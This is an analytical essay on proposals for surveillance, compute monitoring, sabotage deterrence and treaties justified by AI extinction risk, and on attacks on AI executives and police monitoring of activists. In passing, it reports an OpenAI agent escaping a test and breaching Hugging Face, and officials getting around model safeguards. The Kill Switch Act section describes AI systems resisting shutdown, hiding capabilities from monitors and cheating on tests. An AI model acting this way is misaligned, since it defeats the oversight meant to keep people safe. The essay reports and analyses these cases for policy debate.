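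In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that "democratize" mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Defenders sometimes say that critics exaggerate his claims, and they are right that he does not recommend building such a system now. But a reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online critique of the hypothesis, interprets him too narrowly, insisting that he thinks mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological weapon could kill billions.

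### When the remedy is an existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that an authoritarian state could take over a surveillance system of the kind Bostrom describes. They also think that researchers on existential risk should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking, because these researchers are a small group, mostly at elite universities and with funding from very rich donors, and their views about the future are not typical of humanity's.

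They anticipate the reply that the panopticon is only a thought experiment. Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk that had over 2.5 million views. They take this as evidence of a willingness to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally find unconscionable. Considering a measure is different from justifying it, and Bostrom explicitly leaves the final judgement open. Still, he describes the benefits at length and, by his own account, says "almost nothing" about the downsides, so a reader could easily get a one-sided impression.

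In a 2021 article for the BBC, Kemp gave a historical reason to distrust emergency powers. He described a "stomp reflex", the tendency of governments to respond to a crisis by seizing more power. Such powers can long outlast the crisis. Egypt, for example, was under a state of emergency for nearly all the years from 1967 to 2012. The American government justified its bulk collection of phone records under a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and continued it until 2015. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. This record makes a government's assurance that a programme is necessary and temporary poor evidence that it is either, though surveillance might still prevent a catastrophe.

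The economist Bryan Caplan used the concept of existential risk to argue against world government in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have ended partly because committed leaders died and less committed ones succeeded them, and partly because people could see that freer countries were doing better. New technology might let a regime choose its successors more reliably, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison, so a totalitarian world government might never end. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and at 25% if only one country remained.

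Suppose, as a guess, that an invention would otherwise have a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that surveillance and a world authority would halve that risk. They would then reduce the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. A defender of these measures would have to show that they don't increase the chance of permanent tyranny by more than that, because if they did, they would make an existential catastrophe more likely overall. The case for them is weaker still if humanity would recover from the disaster they prevent.

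Bostrom replies that a surveillance system could require several independent bodies to approve its use, and reveal only the information an investigator needs. He also argues that if a well-meaning government built a careful system in calm times, it might prevent another government from building a more dangerous one in a panic. The safeguards would help against officials who break the rules, but much less against a government that can change the rules. The second reply works only if intrusive surveillance is likely anyway. Neither reply overcomes Caplan's objection, but Caplan and Kemp give no reason to oppose background checks in dangerous laboratories.

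Cremer and Kemp do not object to strict control of AI either. They criticise the philosopher Toby Ord for recommending research on safe AI instead of measures such as moratoria, transparency rules or surveys of citizens. They think the people who bear the risks should help decide what to do about them.

### Watching chips instead of people

Compute monitoring means tracking AI chips and large data centres to learn who is training powerful AI systems. It is feasible because a few companies design and make nearly all the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A government could register chips when they are sold, require owners to declare the chips' location, and inspect large sites. It would be monitoring chip sellers, data centre operators and customers who rent a lot of computing power, but not ordinary chatbot users.

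In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking what the chips are doing by having them occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. To verify the developer's records, an inspector could later compare them with the snapshots and repeat short stretches of the training. Nobody would need to read users' conversations. Such checks are hard to build because an owner with physical control of the chips must not be able to defeat them, and a foreign inspector must not be able to use them to steal the model.

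Rules on AI training usually apply above some amount of computation, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. A fixed limit therefore allows increasingly dangerous models, which gives somebody who thinks extinction is likely a reason to keep lowering it. Lowering it would extend the rules to smaller companies, universities and perhaps eventually individuals, so monitoring chips could gradually become a way of monitoring people.

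The three best-known proposals for stopping or deterring dangerous AI projects differ over who should do the watching:

| | Who would be watched | By whom | Limits on the watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Buyers of AI chips and operators of large clusters in every country | States that join the ban, and their intelligence services | None specified in detail |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Rival states' AI projects, including their staff | Each major power's spies and hackers | Mainly the fear of retaliation |
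| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Owners of even small clusters of AI chips, and some AI researchers | An international body and national agencies | Written thresholds and agreed inspection procedures |

### Yudkowsky and air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. His March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and set a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by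 airstrike".

He was describing action by states to enforce an international agreement, and he has repeatedly condemned violence by individuals. Many laws and treaties ultimately depend on someone being willing to use force, so the idea of an air strike is not absurd in itself. But he also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, and an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start such a war.

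Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is and how likely the strike is to prevent it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%. This is high enough to justify serious precautions, but a nuclear war could kill billions, and one large training run accounts for only part of the 5%. Yudkowsky's conclusion is much easier to defend if one shares his near-certainty that AI will cause extinction.

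The United Nations Charter is also an obstacle, because it allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A country that had never signed the ban would not have broken a commitment by building a computer cluster, and building one is not an armed attack. The United States, China and Russia could each veto approval for a strike on its own territory. In practice, the threat of force would weigh mainly on weaker states, not on the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

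### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They think a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and believe something like it already exists.

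Sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the rival project, then covertly interfere with its training runs or chips, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper recommends that states make these threats clear, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and consider inspections that would make attacks unnecessary. It also recommends tracking chips to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. The plan is partly a reply to proposals for a national race to superintelligence, such as Aschenbrenner's.

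Deterrence requires each side to know which actions will provoke an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but a company improves its models continuously, and outsiders may not see when an ordinary project becomes a bid for superintelligence. A government could misread the evidence and attack too early, or attack too late because the rival had hidden its progress. The attack might also fail to stop the project, because bombs destroy chips but not researchers' knowledge or copies of a model stored elsewhere. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that a state can hit such buildings, but did not show that it could stop an AI project spread across several sites.

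The defence of the sabotage plan is that sabotage need only delay a project, and that rivals will consider it whether or not anybody writes a strategy. This supports the recommendation for clearer communication, but is less convincing as an argument that the situation would be stable. The plan also protects civilians less than an inspection system would, because spies decide in secret whom to watch and the people affected cannot appeal to a court.

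### The MIRI draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI wrote a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more powerful general AI while people continued to use existing systems. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring of them. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. Many existing models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty would stop new development well below the frontier.

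The proposed agreement would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as the largest companies. Governments would track chips from manufacture onwards, and inspectors would check where they were and how their owners used them. If a state found a dangerous project that diplomacy could not stop, the agreement would allow that state to take protective action, which could include sabotage or force.

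The draft also uses the argument about extinction to limit what people may study and publish, restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This follows from the problem of falling thresholds. If somebody published a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the computation, inspectors could no longer rely on the size of a cluster. National agencies would therefore need to know who works in the relevant fields, question researchers and hear from whistleblowers.

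The United States has tried something similar with nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Bostrom recounts that the article's author argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny. A ban on AI research would face the same objection on a much larger scale, because useful ideas about training can come from many fields and from ordinary commercial work.

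Defenders can reply that democracies already license dangerous work and keep some weapons research secret, and that a publicly agreed ban is better than secret sabotage. That is a fair case for narrow limits on particular methods, but a weaker one for restricting a category as broad as research that brings superintelligence closer, because officials would have wide discretion over what it covers. The draft's main practical weakness is that the political will it needs does not exist, as its authors acknowledge.

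### What governments have adopted

By late November 2026, no government appeared to have put the public under surveillance or restricted speech on the stated grounds that AI could cause human extinction. Governments had adopted some milder measures that resemble parts of these proposals, mostly for other reasons.

Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computer clusters. The order cited national security, the economy and public health and safety, and its list of dangerous capabilities included evading human control through deception. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a 2023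 speech while the Act was being negotiated. The Act's introduction mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, but not extinction.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI also addresses some of the concerns of people who fear extinction from AI. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe. But it sets the threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. All these laws provide for monitoring companies and their models, not what citizens say about AI.

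American federal policy has mostly relied on cooperation instead. The law firm briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back, the AI Kill Switch* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Warner would replace voluntary government access to new frontier models with compulsory review by the National Security Agency. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S.2938, would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing programme. It defines both loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators. In September 2026, the United States persuaded the G20 countries to endorse non-binding principles that favour light regulation.

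**Chip location.** The proposed American rules on tracking chips are a response to smuggling. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses location checks as a way to enforce the export controls.

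The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the government could use inspections, declarations by companies, or signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could meet them. In November, legislators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

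The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries and is meant to detect whether they have been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". The government would not learn from it what an American company was training in an American data centre. Rehman complains that the inspections are only "periodic", so smugglers could prepare for them, and that the government would have a year to introduce the checks.

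The act, like other export controls aimed at a rival, does not depend on arguments about extinction. It could still help enforce a future treaty, since chips that report their location for an export ban could also report it to international inspectors.

The American government has already forced a frontier company to withdraw its models. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US and including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order to pull its top AI* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) states that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards.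 The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The government used export law and was concerned with who could use the models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

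Four kinds of incident would allow such an order: an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage; it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have 15 days to report an incident. The department could order a slowdown or a complete shutdown in proportion to the incident, then inspect the company to check that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

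These incidents closely match the fears of people who worry about extinction. Unlike the case for the Chip Security Act, the case for this bill rests mostly on the possibility that AI could escape human control. But the text does not mention extinction. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu speaks of "catastrophic harm" and Moran of keeping humans in control of technology. Only one supporter, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, mentions extinction, and he says that preventing it will take more work. Another supporter calls the bill necessary to guarantee American leadership in AI. The sponsors accept that humans could lose control of AI, which is part of the argument about extinction, but they do not base the bill on the risk of extinction itself.

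The sponsors also cite a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident cannot have prompted the original draft, because the text Lieu posted is dated July 13 and OpenAI disclosed the breach about a week later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the department might not have been able to use its new power.

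*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), an opinion piece, warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a Whim". That is an exaggeration, because the department must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. A company could also ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, though asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. But a hostile official could find a pretext quite easily, because the bill defines an incident loosely. AI systems often pursue slightly wrong goals, such as passing a software test by cheating, and the bill requires no minimum harm in such cases.

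Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user account that they or the department identified as posing a risk of an incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms of service. After an incident, the department could order such a suspension. The bill gives the company, but not the user, a right to appeal. It does not require companies to monitor users' opinions, and losing a chatbot account is much less serious than arrest. Still, terms of service can forbid many lawful things. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting suspensions to credible risks of serious harm, excluding lawful speech, and letting users appeal. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

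## The record of violence against AI companies and data centres

Most opponents of AI ask for laws, bring lawsuits or try to stop construction. A few have used fire or guns. Any case for monitoring the rest depends heavily on the number of these attacks and the attackers' motives. The United States has had very few. The best documented is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, whose alleged attacker wrote about human extinction. Europe has a longer record of sabotage, mostly by anarchists who cited war, surveillance and the environment.

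### How many attacks there have been

Lubrano (2026) writes in *War Against Technology* that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and that existing databases list many of the attacks under broader labels such as "anarchist" or "radical environmentalist". According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, counter-terrorism specialists have paid more attention to how extremists might use AI than to AI as a target.

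Lubrano lists most of the main incidents since the autumn of 2025. In *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), the Soufan Center, a security research organisation, adds a fire in Nepal. Fortune (2026) adds the shots near Altman's home.

| Date | Place | What happened | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Kathmandu | Demonstrators set fire to a data centre and disrupted internet access across Nepal | Anger about corruption and unemployment, not AI |
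| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Anarchists set fire to the building site of an AI data centre | The owner's alleged role in surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Anarchists burned power cables, cutting off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Fossil fuels and the energy use of AI data centres |
| April 6, 2026 | Indianapolis | Someone fired 13 shots at a city councillor's home | A planned data centre, according to a note |
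| April 7, 2026 | Pisa and the Bourges area | Anarchists used incendiary devices at a research centre's building site and at electrical facilities | Links between technology, research and war |
| April 10, 2026 | San Francisco | A man threw a firebomb at Altman's home and tried to enter OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction, according to his alleged writings |
| April 12, 2026 | San Francisco | Two people allegedly fired at Altman's home from a car | Unknown |

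The total depends on what one includes. The French electrical facilities supplied arms factories, so that attack hardly counts as anti-AI violence. The Berlin arsonists named AI, but as one grievance among several. A broad count of anti-technology attacks would run to dozens, as the Vulkangruppe, the group behind the Berlin fire, has alone carried out at least 13 since 2011. A strict count would include only American attacks with evidence of a motive concerning AI or data centres, which are those of April 6 and April 10. It would exclude the homemade explosives that the American Security Project blamed on both protesters and anti-AI groups.

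Two attacks are few by American standards. Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year. The two attacks of April 2026 equal a twelfth of that yearly average. The comparison is rough because the CSIS count includes foiled plots, and some foiled plots against AI companies may not be public.

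Even a few attacks can be the start of something larger. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, uses the history of how new terrorist causes emerge to judge what may follow. Radical environmentalism is an obvious precedent. In 2002 the FBI estimated that the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front had committed more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996 and caused over $43 million in damage, though they had killed nobody. Their members worked in loose cells that struck repeatedly, claimed responsibility and taught others their methods. Some European anarchists who attack technology work similarly. The two American attacks look different, since Lubrano cites both as examples of violence by people without ties to particular ideologies or networks. He thinks separate attackers are converging on similar targets, but he does not see a coordinated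 international campaign.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the FBI's account of the attack. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Less than 90 minutes later, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. The FBI reported no injuries.

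Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. The state charges are more serious and include two counts of attempted murder. According to the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), he had travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets, and attacked when Altman was likely to be asleep.

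Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender had called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In July the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which in California allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage.

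The police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The evidence that he feared extinction is much stronger. Police found a three-part document on him, according to Villalobos, and he had apparently emailed a version of it to people at his former college that day. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and said that if he was going to advocate killing he "must lead by example". In the second, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", he discussed the danger of AI to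 humanity. The third was a letter to Altman, in case Altman survived. Fortune reported that a blog believed to be his also predicted that AI would cause human extinction.

These writings show his stated reason, which may differ from the cause. If his lawyers are right about the psychosis, it may help explain why he acted on a belief that many others hold peacefully. Another influence was unrelated to AI. In a podcast interview months earlier, he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives, according to Lubrano (2026) in *A Silent Escalation*, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. The Mangione case gave him an example of how to attack, though fear of extinction may have determined his choice of target.

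The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes his alleged progression from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to approval of martyrdom, which is uncomfortable for people who campaign on AI safety. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development until it is safe, and he posted regularly on its online forum. After the attack, the group and many other organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from him and from violence.

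In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a man who had been active in Stop AI, a protest group that wants to end the development of superintelligence. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police and the major AI companies about him. No attack on OpenAI took place, so the incident does not belong in a count of attacks. It does show that activists may notice danger in a colleague before the police do, and are more likely to report it if they trust the police not to treat them all as suspects.

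US Attorney Craig Missakian said that prosecutors would treat the Altman case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, so the label would mainly affect the investigation and the sentence. The document partly supports the label, since its author wanted others to follow his example and addressed a warning to a whole industry.

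### The shooting in Indianapolis

On the morning of April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his son were there. Gibson had supported a developer's request to rezone land for a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighbourhood. CBS News reported that his photographs show bullet holes, shattered glass and a note outside the front door reading "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, but had not identified a suspect when they announced it. The FBI helped with the investigation.

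Without a suspect, the note is almost the only evidence of motive. Its three words make opposition to the data centre the most likely motive, but they don't show whether the writer was concerned about electricity bills, noise, jobs or AI itself, and they don't mention extinction. According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), opposition to data centres had been widespread around Indianapolis but had not turned violent before. Gibson said he still supported the project.

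The neighbourhood group opposing the data centre condemned the shooting in a statement quoted by Mirror Indy (2026), saying "We will not allow violence to define this movement". The group had a practical reason as well as a moral one, because a councillor who has been shot at can more easily dismiss opponents who speak at public meetings.

### What angers people

Local effects are the most common reason for opposing a particular data centre. Residents object to noise, heavy water use and rising electricity bills, and often doubt that a site with few permanent staff will benefit them much. Data centres use up to 26% of Virginia's electricity. The Soufan Center cites a finding that hundreds of local opposition groups were active in 42 states by the end of 2025. With so many groups, one shooting is a very poor reason to suspect the members of any of them.

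Fear for jobs is broader, since it extends to people who don't live near a data centre. The Soufan Center cites a Gallup finding that 61% of Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Calls to destroy data centres before they destroy people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in the hostile posts the center read in 2025.

Such posts often also express anger at large companies and rich executives. In an Emerson College poll taken after Mangione's arrest, 41% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. Few of those respondents would kill anyone, but a would-be attacker could infer from the figure that he would have admirers. The alleged perpetrator of the attack on Altman's home received some online support, though far less than Mangione did.

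Hostility to technology is much older than the current AI industry. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996 in a campaign against industrial society. Other extremists killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, and shot and wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in 2012. Such extremists see AI as the latest part of a system they already wanted to destroy. They include anarchists, eco-fascists and others who agree on little else, which is why Lubrano objects to treating anti-technology violence as a purely left-wing problem.

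Lubrano sorts the grievances behind such violence into threats to people's material security, identity, and existence. His "existential" category covers the belief that certain technologies are fundamentally incompatible with humanity, which is broader than existential risk. Kaczynski would fit it, although he wrote mainly about freedom and dignity, not about machines escaping control. Most people who fear extinction from AI don't want to abolish technology, and some of them build AI. A researcher who counted every "existential" grievance as fear of an AI takeover would greatly overestimate how many attackers share that fear. Among the incidents since autumn 2025, there is direct evidence of that fear only in the attack on Altman's home.

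In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article in West Point's counter-terrorism journal, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests why such different grievances might lead to attacks on individuals. When an AI system harms someone, it is often unclear who made the decision, so people may direct their anger at whoever is visible. He also expects attackers to turn to easier targets, such as local officials, as executives acquire better security. The Indianapolis shooting is only weak evidence of this shift, because it took place four days before the attack on Altman's home, and a gunman angry about a rezoning vote would have had a reason to choose Gibson however well guarded Altman was.

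### Threats and attacks

Online threats are far more common than attacks. The Soufan Center reported in November 2025 that threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the previous year, and in May 2026 that sabotage was still the threat it found most often. It described the violent comments as small in number but growing. The two briefs are good evidence that such threats exist, but they include neither a count nor the share of comments that were violent, so they are weak evidence of how fast the threats are increasing.

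The threats also predicted the April attacks poorly. People online mostly threatened buildings, while the attackers in Indianapolis and San Francisco went to people's homes. The Soufan Center's finding that local officials had become frequent targets of abuse over data centres was, in hindsight, a more useful warning.

Making a threat takes almost no effort, whereas an attack takes preparation. Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama compiled addresses, crossed several states with a gun, and obtained kerosene. An investigator would have learned more from any of these steps than from his opinions about AI. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the government can punish a threat only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take it as a threat of violence. Simply stating opposition to a data centre never meets that standard,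 and a remark like "Somebody should burn that place down" often doesn't either.

Some threats do come before attacks, so the police cannot ignore them all. Moreno-Gama's reported remark about "Luigi'ing" executives might have justified a closer look at him, but not at everyone else on the forum where he posted.

### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reports that after the attack on Altman's home, both industry leaders and critics of AI questioned whether apocalyptic talk was making violence more likely. Such talk is not incitement under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Predicting that AI will kill everyone is not advocating violence, but it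 could still make violence more likely, which is the point in dispute.

Existential-risk arguments may encourage violence by making it seem justified. If a company is about to cause eight billion deaths, killing its chief executive can look like defending others. Moreno-Gama's alleged document discussed "impending extinction" and listed people to attack. A deadline makes the reasoning more dangerous, because someone who expects extinction within a few years may think there is no time for elections or treaties. Opposition to abortion is a precedent. Most people who believe that abortion kills children have never hurt anyone, but extremists murdered eleven people in attacks on American abortion providers between 1993 and 2015.

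Those who reject the charge can point out that violence does not follow from the premise. If someone killed an OpenAI executive, the company would keep its chips and researchers and appoint a successor, and its competitors would carry on. The killing would also discredit the campaign for laws and treaties that might reduce the danger. Even Yudkowsky, who would accept air strikes by states, condemns attacks by individuals. Campaigners' own beliefs about what would work therefore give them a reason to denounce attacks beyond protecting their reputations.

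The record also suggests that warnings of extinction have little effect on violence, if any. They have been front-page news since 2023 and have led to one known attack in the United States, allegedly by a man in a mental health crisis. Even a very small effect on each reader can still lead to a murder when millions are reading. But warnings about climate change or dangerous medicines carry the same risk, and few people think scientists should stop giving those.

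It would also be odd to blame only the activists, since Altman himself signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. If the warnings are mistaken, the remedy is to show why, and if they are right, silence could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. Speakers can still reasonably be asked to say plainly how uncertain they are, to reject violence explicitly, and to avoid describing named individuals as murderers. The last matters most because accusing a named person gives an attacker a specific target, which a general warning about a technology does not.

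The industry's own language may add to the danger. Executives often present ever more powerful AI as inevitable, which implies that voting, protesting and writing to legislators are pointless. Someone who believes that has one less reason to avoid violence. Among extremism researchers, the Soufan Center found anger at decisions that people considered undemocratic, and Lubrano argues that ignoring or repressing the concerns of people harmed by technology could push some of them towards extremism.

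This is plausible, but the American cases offer little support for it. The man who wrote "Your Last Warning" apparently believed that executives could still be frightened into changing course, and his letter urged Altman to "redeem" himself if he lived. The Indianapolis gunman chose a councillor whose vote could affect a planning decision. Both seem to have thought that fear might still change the outcome.

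Lubrano's argument applies more strongly to governments. He warns that treating peaceful critics of technology as security threats will strengthen the most radical groups, which already tell their followers that technology serves surveillance and repression.

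## Police and intelligence monitoring of opponents

American police were circulating warnings about opponents of data centres before the attacks of April 2026. In December 2025 an intelligence office in Philadelphia told other agencies that extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres in the region. Its evidence included threatening posts, but also a meme and references to a science fiction novel. Offices in New York, Virginia and western Pennsylvania wrote similar reports. The police force that protects Congress also wrote one after the Indianapolis shooting.

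### How a report travels

Many of these reports come from fusion centers, offices where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. The United States set them up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that one agency's warning would reach the others.

Intelligence work on public anger usually starts when an analyst in a police department or at the Department of Homeland Security flags an online post that looks threatening. A fusion center combines such posts with news stories and federal reports into an intelligence bulletin, which briefs police about a particular threat. The center then shares the bulletin with other centers and agencies. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes such bulletins about people who oppose Flock's cameras, which record the number plates of passing cars. Officials tried to link political opponents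 of the cameras with vigilantes who destroy them.

Private companies sometimes do the initial monitoring. Sledge and Biddle recall that Pennsylvania's homeland security office once paid a contractor for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking, and that Governor Ed Rendell apologised for it in 2010. AI companies also have their own reasons to watch activists. Anthropic was building a system to track anti-AI activism in September 2026, according to Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026).

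The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis circulates local reports nationally, sharing intelligence with tens of thousands of officials. According to a 2023 article in Just Security, this intelligence is often unverified and sometimes false, yet local police rely on it because it comes from the federal government. Repeating weak evidence can also make it look stronger. If a federal analyst summarises some posts and a fusion center cites the summary, an officer in another state may think two agencies reached the same conclusion independently, when both relied on the same posts.

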